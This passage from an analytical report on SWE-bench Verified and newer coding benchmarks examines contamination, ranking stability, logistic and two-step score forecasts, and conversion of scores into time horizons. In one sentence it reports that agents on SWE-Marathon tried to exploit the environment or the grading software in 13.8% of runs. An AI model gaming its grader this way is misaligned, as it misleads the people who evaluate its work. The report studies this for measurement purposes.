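With only ten tasks, the scores are imprecise. Fable's score corresponds to 31 successes in 80 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 11 points if the runs were independent. But a model tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task, and if it always did, the margin would be about 30 points. The scores are good evidence that these ten tasks were hard for models that had solved nearly all of Verified, but poor evidence of how often the models would succeed in another company's code. They also don't show how much of the difficulty came from the code being private, because the requests were also less detailed and the work involved several connected services.

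### Vaguer requests and longer jobs

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* contrasts its instructions with those of SWE-bench Pro. Pro's Google Books prompt has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. Snorkel's example of a realistic request is a 639-character chat message that mentions none.

A short request leaves the model free to choose names and structure, so fixed tests won't work. Snorkel instead has an AI agent write tests to suit each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. A patch must also meet quality standards, and it fails if, for example, it is at least twice the permitted size. The tasks come from pull requests that open-source projects merged after February 2026, and experienced contributors to those projects wrote most of the original fixes.

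Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% in late July, according to Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Snorkel promotes its own datasets in the same post, and low scores help show that developers need harder data. Strict grading also lowers the scores, because a working but poor-quality solution counts as a failure, as it would for the maintainers in METR's study.

Length is another obstacle. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens each. By comparison, Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million per task on Verified, according to Vals AI. The leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. In 13.8% of all runs, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grading software.

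### Separating difficulty from exposure

It is tempting to treat the drop from Verified to another benchmark as the part of the Verified score that came from known answers. But these benchmarks also differ in other ways:

| Benchmark | Model | Verified | Other benchmark | What differs besides exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 43% | Language |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 65.3% | Projects, scaffold |
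| SWE-bench Pro, public | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | Size, language, added requirements |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25.0% | Vaguer requests, quality standards |
| Real-SWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 16.2% | Vaguer requests, connected services, scaffold |

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that Pro is harder than Verified but still take the fall from over 70% to 23% as proof that Verified scores depended materially on training and on quirks of the test. They link the 23% to code that is not publicly available, but that score comes from Pro's public tasks, in the runs that Scale cut short. Even a model that had never seen any of the answers would do worse on 100-line changes than on 14-line ones.

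A fairer test would use two sets of tasks, collected from the same projects by the same rules, with one set older than the end of model A's training data and the other newer. A second model, B, whose training data ended before either set, would show how much harder the newer tasks are. The effect of exposure is then

(A on old tasks − A on new tasks) − (B on old tasks − B on new tasks)

Suppose A falls from 80% to 60% and B from 50% to 40%. The newer tasks are about 10 points harder, which accounts for B's drop and half of A's, and exposure explains the other half of A's. This comparison works best when both models score in the middle of the range, because differences shrink near 0% and 100%. Another approach is to keep the tasks and disguise the code, as Chen and colleagues did.

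Kabir's results provide a small part of such a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 42% of the Multilingual tasks from 2021 or earlier and 44% of those from 2025, few of which it could have seen. If it had relied heavily on remembered fixes, it should have done better on the older tasks. However, only 16 tasks were from 2025, so the comparison could have missed a difference of 20 points in either direction.

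SWE-bench Pro allows a larger comparison, because nobody outside Scale and the start-ups should have seen the commercial tasks. If later models improved by learning the public answers, their scores should have risen much more on the public tasks than on the commercial ones. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026, which makes it possible to check:

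| Model | Released | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Share of public score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | Before Pro | 23.3% | 14.9% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Before Pro | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | After Pro | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | After Pro | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |

On the commercial tasks, the later models kept at least as large a share of their public scores as the earlier ones did. Their losses look slightly larger when compared as odds instead of percentages, and the commercial scores have margins of error of up to 6 points, so this comparison could miss a modest effect of exposure. Scale also changed its scaffold and limits between the two pairs. Still, the best commercial score rose from 17.8% to 51.5%, which is hard to explain by memorised public answers.

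The held-out tasks would give a cleaner result, since they differ from the public ones mainly in being unpublished. But Scale's leaderboards do not include scores for them.

### Whether the ranking carries over

Models that are far apart on Verified usually keep their order elsewhere. Snorkel and Vals AI both used mini-SWE-agent, so their results are fairly easy to compare:

| Model | Verified (Vals AI) | Senior SWE-Bench |
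|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 86.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 15.9% |

Of the fifteen possible pairs of models, ten are more than five points apart on Verified. In nine of those ten, the model with the higher Verified score also did better on Senior SWE-Bench. In the tenth, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Opus 4.8 on Verified but trailed it by only 0.6 points on Senior SWE-Bench. The order reversed on Senior SWE-Bench in two of the five closer pairs.

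On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, the models also rank in the same order as on Verified. Lu and colleagues reported scores of 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8% for Kimi K2.6.

When models have similar Verified scores, their order is a poor guide to how they will rank on other software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored between 79.6% and 80.8% on Verified, according to developers' figures and Steel.dev's leaderboard. In SWE-rebench's February batch, they ranged from 65.3% for Opus 4.6 to 54.6% for MiniMax M2.5. That gap is only about six tasks, but it suggests that the models differ more than their Verified scores show. On Real-SWE, three models whose Verified scores at Vals AI were within a point of each other finished in reverse order, with GLM 5.3 at 28.8%, Grok 4.6 at 23.8% and GPT-5.6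 Sol at 16.2%.

Changing the scaffold can reverse two models' ranking on the same tasks. When CAIS ran SWE-bench Pro with a plain command line, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. When Scale ran it with mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9%. CAIS also hid the project history and blocked GitHub, which may have affected the two models differently.

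Newer benchmarks also rank the leading models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by five points on Real-SWE, but GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 42.8% to 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 65.5% to 56.3% on FrontierSWE, according to the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page from November 2026. That table includes neither Verified nor Pro.

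## Extrapolating the score itself

A SWE-bench Verified score is weak evidence about many other kinds of software work, but forecasts of the score itself are easy to check. Several groups published such forecasts in early 2025, and nearly all were too high for that year. But by June 2026 the record had passed every score they had predicted.

### Straight lines and logistic curves

The simplest method is to draw a straight line through past scores. The record rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% in November 2025, an average of 3.18 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 106% in July 2026. A straight line can work for a few months in the middle of the range, but it eventually predicts scores above 100%, which are impossible.

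A logistic curve avoids this problem. It is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and more and more slowly towards 100%:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *s* is the share of tasks solved, *t* is time, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the steepness. This shape is roughly what we would expect if most tasks are of medium difficulty and models improve steadily, because many tasks would come within reach around the middle of the period and only a few hard ones would remain at the end.

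The curve is easier to work with as odds, meaning tasks passed divided by tasks failed. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the *log-odds*, which follow a straight line:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt

At a score of 33.2%, the odds are 0.50 and the log-odds −0.70. At 80.9%, the odds are 4.24 and the log-odds 1.44. The log-odds rose by 2.14 in 15 months, or 0.143 a month, so the odds grew by about 15% a month and doubled roughly every five months. Eight more months of this growth would raise the odds to 13.3, which corresponds to a score of 93%.

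The record in July 2026 was 96.0%, three points above the curve, which doesn't reach that score until November. That error looks small for a forecast based on two data points, but the curve was further off earlier in the year. It gives 86% for early February, when the record was 81%, and 89% for early April, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 94%.

### Ceilings below 100%

If some tasks are impossible, the curve should level off below 100%. A forecaster can allow for this by adding a ceiling, *L*:

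s(t) = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

The table shows what different ceilings would have predicted from the same two scores.

| Method | Early February 2026 | Early April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 89% | 95% | 106% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Logistic, ceiling 84% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Actual record | 81% | 94% | 96% |

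OpenAI's detailed audit implies a ceiling of 84% if no model can pass a flawed task. In February this ceiling gave the best forecast of the four, but it was 11 points too low by April and 12 points too low by July. The straight line, the crudest method, came closest in April, which shows that one good prediction is weak evidence for a method.

Past scores are rarely enough to locate the ceiling, because curves with different ceilings look much alike until they are close to levelling off. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the more gradually levelling Gompertz, to the record scores on five other benchmarks. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For two mathematics benchmarks the straight line did best by this criterion, although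 scores can't rise past 100%. For HumanEval, a set of short programming puzzles, the best curve had a ceiling of 104%. The estimated ceilings for two tests of knowledge, 94% and 92%, are possible, but each is based on only seven or eight record scores.

Forecasters therefore often choose the ceiling themselves. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used an uncertain ceiling, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, for RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. They found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date of saturation by about half a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* set the same benchmark's ceiling at 1.5 and noted that the choice hardly affected the forecast, because scores were still far below the ceiling.

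SWE-bench Verified was in the opposite position in early 2026. With the score at 81%, the choice between a ceiling of 84% and one of 100% affected the forecast more than anything else in the calculation. Treating the ceiling as uncertain would have been more honest than picking one, but it would not have made the forecast accurate. Weighting the three ceilings in the table equally gives 88% for July, and even the highest ceiling gives only 93%.

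### The first point and the scaffold

The two scores in the worked example are also a choice. The table keeps the 100% ceiling and changes one score at a time.

| First score | November 2025 score | Monthly growth in odds | Forecast for July 2026 | Reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Agentless, August 2024: 33.2% | 80.9% | 15% | 93% | April 2026 |
| GPT-4o with SWE-agent, August 2024: 23% | 80.9% | 19% | 95% | March 2026 |
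| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 49.0% | 80.9% | 12% | 91% | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025: 72.7% | 80.9% | 8% | 89% | September 2026 |
| GPT-4o with Agentless, August 2024: 33.2% | 76.4% (Vals AI) | 13% | 90% | July 2026 |

The forecasts for July differ by six points, but the forecast dates for reaching 90% range from March to September, because near the top of the curve a small difference in score corresponds to a long stretch of time. The range of scores therefore greatly understates the uncertainty for anyone who needs a date, for example to have safeguards ready before models reach a certain level.

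Part of the growth in odds in the second row comes from better software around the model, because the row starts with GPT-4o's score in a weak scaffold and ends with the score Anthropic got for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own scaffold. The last row has the reverse problem, since it starts with the best scaffold OpenAI tried and ends with a minimal one. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade caused a similar break in a series that otherwise looks continuous.

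Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a forecast tied to a date is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system as well as about a fitted curve. If a new version shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, a forecaster can correct for it by subtracting that amount. Costa compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found that the shift was roughly constant in log-odds but not in percentage points. For SWE-bench Verified, a fixed correction would have stopped working, because the gap between developers' scores and Vals AI's had closed by mid-2026.

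*AI in 2030* also plots a trend for SWE-bench Verified, using scores that developers reported themselves, some from undisclosed methods. Epoch AI considered this harmless because the public leaderboard showed a similar trend. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2030, but over a few months the difference between developers' scores and the leaderboard's can matter as much as a new model.

### Forecasting through general ability

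The score history of one benchmark has very few data points. A *two-step* forecast gets around this by first predicting models' general capability and then converting that into a score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared this approach with direct forecasts.

They tried two measures of general ability. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks. The first step fits a straight line to the leading models' ability *z* over time, and the second fits a logistic curve from ability to score:

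z = ct + d

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(ez + f))

In the second formula, the *e* that multiplies *z* is a fitted number, not the mathematical constant. Substituting the first formula into the second gives log-odds of *ect* + *ed* + *f*, which is a straight line in time, so a two-step forecast from release dates is still a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. But its slope rests on different evidence, because the second step can use every model that has a score, including those that never held the record.

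Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six general benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) for leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
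| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute in both two-step methods, which was convenient because companies no longer disclose how much compute they use. For coding agents, Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that uses Elo ratings, which are available for nearly all public models. However, the test was limited. Some of its periods covered only two months, and none of the six benchmarks involved agents, while the forecast for SWE-bench Verified extended almost a year ahead.

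They made two forecasts in February 2025. The *low-elicitation* forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The *high-elicitation* forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The scaffold made a large difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple one and 62.2% in the best public one.

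| Forecast | Start of 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 54% | January 2028 |
| High elicitation | 87% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) |

(Another passage in the paper gives 55% and 85% for the start of 2026.) The high-elicitation forecast for January was about six points above the actual record of 80.9%, which is within the method's usual error. Its date for 90% was a month early, since Mythos Preview passed that mark in April, but its interval spanned almost two years and would have covered many other outcomes too.

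The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. No later result uses the same setup, but the closest comparison is Vals AI's run of Claude Opus 4.5 in a minimal scaffold, which scored 76.4% in late 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% in Vals AI's testing, a year and a half before the date forecast for 90%.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because their method left out *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This omission probably explains much of the error. They also assumed that a good scaffold would still add 33 points in January 2026, but for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's score was only 4.5 points above Vals AI's.

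*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is a more recent version of the first step. It extends the trend in a general capability score and predicts that leading models will improve over three years by twice as much as they did between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Turning this forecast into a benchmark score still requires the second step, which can go wrong if companies train models specifically for the benchmark, because a model's coding score can then rise faster than its general ability.

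### What forecasters expected for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the best score by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the results. The 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and most expected AI to progress quickly. Their median forecast was 88%.

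Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had similar questions with far fewer participants. *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) was open for eight days in February and had 10 forecasters. Their combined forecast had a median of 94.2%, with a one-in-four chance of a score below 90.5%. A second version, listed on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, stood at 89.3% with 12 forecasters.

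| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Predicted score | Points above the actual 80.9% | When the record passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | 87% | 6 | April 2026 |
| AI Digest survey, median | 88% | 7 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, 12 forecasters | 89.3% | 8 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, 10 forecasters | 94.2% | 13 | June 2026 |

The first three forecasts missed the score by 6 to 8 points, but their timing was off by only a little over three months. The forecasters were all looking at much the same data and the same few announcements, so the forecasts are not independent successes or failures.

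One of those announcements was the early o3's 71.7%. A logistic curve fitted through that score and GPT-4o's 33.2% from four months earlier would have reached over 99% by the end of 2025, so the 88% forecast was cautious by comparison. But the released o3 scored lower, so the forecasters started from a score that no publicly available model had yet reached.

Participants gave several reasons for high forecasts. Some thought reasoning models were particularly suited to the tasks, some that companies were working hard to raise this score, and others that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score didn't end up closer to 90%. But the S-curve argument is flawed, because a logistic curve is steepest at 50% and has already begun to flatten at 72%. At 90% it rises less than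 half as fast as at 72%.

In its review, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped the score near 80%. It cited an error rate of 5% to 10% and its own runs, in which models had together solved 87% of the tasks. It concluded that forecasters should not change their views much because of the overshoot. That advice looks sound, because in April a single model solved more tasks than all the earlier models had between them, which showed that 87% was not a ceiling.

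Skill at forecasting other things did little to prevent errors on SWE-bench Verified. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, came tenth of 413 participants in the survey. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, SWE-bench Verified was the question on which he did worst relative to the others, because he expected faster progress.

Forecasts of when the record would reach a given level did somewhat better. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), the median date from nine forecasters was 29 July 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question as 30 June. The top score on the public leaderboard, which accepts systems that make several attempts, was about 75% then. Developers' single-attempt scores did not pass 75% until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so the forecast was one month late by the leaderboard but two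 months early by single-attempt scores. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the forecast from 15 people was for a time 7 January 2026, which was three months too early.

### The 85% in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over its own development within about two years. In a footnote, it predicts a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. One of its writers later said that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

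The AI Futures Project judged progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It took 72% as the starting score and Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the result, a rise of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. Across all of AI 2027's numerical predictions, the group estimated that progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had described.

The 19% depends heavily on the starting score, which the scenario did not state. Commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a post from that July, pointed out that other starting scores were just as defensible. Keeping the same kind of score at both ends gives a kinder result:

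| Kind of score | Around publication | By summer 2025 | Share of the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard | 65% | 75.2% | 51% |
| Anthropic, several attempts per task | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, written that autumn, went further and called the prediction remarkably close, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5's September score of 82%. That score also used several attempts per task. With one attempt, the model scored 77.2%. The prediction was therefore a month early and either 3 or 8 points too high, depending on which score is used.

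The forecast would have looked sensible to anyone extending recent scores. One commenter listed Anthropic's Sonnet models at 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February and 72.7% in May, a nearly straight line rising about 3.5 points a month. Extending that line to the end of August gives 83%, and fitting a logistic curve through the first and last scores gives 81%. The best single-attempt score was 74.9%, so progress that summer was slower than even a flattening curve would predict.

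*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested, with many caveats, that if the early milestones took twice as long as predicted, the whole scenario might play out by 2029 instead of 2027. On this benchmark, the record reached 85% about twelve months after the scenario's publication instead of the predicted five, or 2.4 times as long. But that ratio depends on when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the company had kept the model secret until the public release of Fable 5 in June, the ratio would have been 2.8. A single benchmark is too coarse to measure progress through a two-year scenario, and the AI Futures Project was right to combine it with other measures.

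### A standstill that looked like a limit

In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Within six weeks of that post, the record passed 90%. Forecasters who had been too optimistic for a year had good reason to lower their expectations in February, but a logistic curve through the two scores OpenAI cited would have been too pessimistic. It predicts 85% for July 2026 and doesn't reach 90% until March 2027.

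*How good is Mythos?* made a similar calculation with the record scores from before Mythos Preview and found the model ten months ahead of the trend. The two-point curve from August 2024 puts the same score only four or five months ahead. Both curves are logistic, but they differ in how much weight they give the flat period. The ten-month lead therefore partly reflects how slowly scores rose in the months before the model.

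A pause of this length had happened before. Developers' released models set no new single-attempt record between October 2024 and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 13 points. The pause that began in November 2025 lasted about four and a half months and also ended with a 13-point rise. The second pause looked more like a limit because three companies released new models during it, and all three scored within a point of the record.

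OpenAI's audit could readily explain that. But if the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved were among the flawed ones, the highest score such a model could reach was already about 90%, and nobody knew how many more of the flawed tasks the next model would pass. In February, it was reasonable to give a limit in the mid-80s some probability, but not to treat it as nearly certain.

The end of the pause is also uncertain, because it depends on which kind of release counts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that its trend dates other models by when they became generally available, while Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. If only publicly available models count, the record passed 90% in June, with Fable 5. That is two months later than if Mythos Preview is included, and three months after the date Pimpale and colleagues predicted.

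The simple logistic curve's forecast for July 2026 was also accurate partly because of factors the curve doesn't model. If known answers supplied 3 to 9 points of the rise from 81% to 96%, as estimated above, the record without them would have been between 87% and 93%. The curve's forecast of 93% would then have been exactly right or up to 6 points too high, instead of 3 points too low.

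## Converting scores into task lengths and capability indices

A score of 96% leaves only four points for improvement, and someone who forecast those points perfectly still wouldn't know how much more of an engineer's work the next models could do. Forecasters therefore convert scores to scales with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete or an index that combines many benchmarks.

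### Calculating a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a skilled person anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. Each model tried each task about eight times.

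For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The fit supplies *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is simpler as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

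Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 is about four times 15, so *β* was close to 1. On a two-hour task, the model's odds of success would be about 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length here is the time a person needs, and the model itself usually works for much less time.

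From 2019 to early 2025, the leading models' 50% horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long but grew at the same rate.

### METR's test on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified to see whether the trend held on tasks they had not chosen. They took six models' results from the benchmark's public records and gave each task a length based on OpenAI's time bands: 3.9 minutes for the shortest band, then 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours.

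The horizon doubled about every 70 days. Most of the contrast with seven months comes from the period, because the six models date from late 2023 and 2024, when progress was faster. On METR's own tasks, the models of 2024 gave a doubling time of 104 days. The remaining difference shows up in the individual horizons:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
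| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The time horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified between Claude 3 Opus and o1. Kwa and colleagues think OpenAI's reviewers underestimated how long the easy tasks take. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so this error would shorten their horizons most and exaggerate the later growth.

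The explanation fits the table well but also undermines the method. If the easiest tasks take a newcomer about 33 minutes, as they did in METR's timed runs, they take at least as long as the 30 minutes METR assigned to the next band. Those two bands contain 455 of the 500 tasks, so a corrected horizon would have to come almost entirely from the other 45.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI at these lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the growth in the table falls within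 the 2-to-30-minute range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether benchmark scores could predict METR's time horizons for models left out of the fit. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average horizon every time. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

### METR's horizons in 2026

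METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. With the new set, the doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023, which was 165 days with the old set.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were still hard enough for the model to fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

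The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

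The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The times for long tasks are especially weak because, in the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

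### What happens to the conversion near 100%

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, one forecaster converted it and Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% into time horizons. The 50% horizon rose from 6 to 34.4 hours, and the 80% horizon from 1.9 to 11 hours. The models were announced 61 days apart, so the horizon would have doubled every 24 days, about five times as fast as METR's trend.

The forecaster had only total scores, so the calculation needed two assumptions. One was that success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's recent results. The other was that the logarithms of the task times follow a bell curve, which the forecaster estimated from the timestamps of the developers' code changes. Under these assumptions, the horizon depends on the score *s* approximately as follows, with the two constants chosen to match the published results:

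h ≈ 0.86 × (s / (1 − s))^1.35 hours

The number of failed tasks is in the denominator, so the horizon shoots up as that number approaches zero:

| Score | Tasks failed | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80.8% | 96 | 6 hours |
| 90.0% | 50 | 17 hours |
| 93.9% | about 30 | 34 hours |
| 96.0% | 20 | 63 hours |
| 97.0% | 15 | 94 hours |
| 99.0% | 5 | 425 hours |

The conversion turns the one-point difference between Anthropic's and Vals AI's scores for Claude Opus 5 into almost a full working week.

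Flawed tasks have an even larger effect. If half of the 30 tasks Mythos Preview failed have tests that reject every fair solution, leaving out those 15 raises its horizon to about 90 hours. If instead all 30 failures were fair but the model passed 15 other tasks only because it had memorized the fix, counting those as failures lowers the horizon to about 20 hours. OpenAI's audit found at least 82 flawed tasks, so an error of 15 in either direction is quite possible.

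The benchmark also has only three tasks estimated to take more than four hours. A 34-hour horizon therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, far beyond nearly all the data.

The problem is clearer in results by time band. If each band is assigned METR's task length, Vals AI's results give a 50% success rate at about 50 minutes for GPT-5 and about 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for o1 was as high as this one for GPT-5, probably because the o1 result came from a stronger scaffold. The same method gives no horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved at least 95% of the tasks in every band, so its success rate never falls towards 50%. The forecaster's method still gives one because it takes the slope from METR's tasks.

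The forecaster acknowledged this weakness and had not published the analysis earlier because SWE-bench Verified scores seemed to level off well below 100%. Without knowing where they would level off, one could derive almost any time horizon from them. The forecaster had not even been sure that a score of 93.9% was possible.

We can't tell from METR's results how far off the converted figure of 34 hours for Mythos Preview was, because it is well above the level at which METR considers its measurements unreliable. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, twice the converted figure of 6 hours, though METR's interval includes 6. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used a capability score based on many benchmarks to predict about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. That is less than half the converted figure and a more believable increase from METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

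### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is another scale that draws on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the original method, which assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

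A computer estimates *C*, *D* and *α* by searching for the values that together come closest to reproducing all the published scores. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose model X has a score only on an easy benchmark, model Z only on a hard one, and model Y on both. Y's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which allows a comparison of X and Z. The paper used 1,324 scores to link 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

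Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version of the model used to calculate the scores. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

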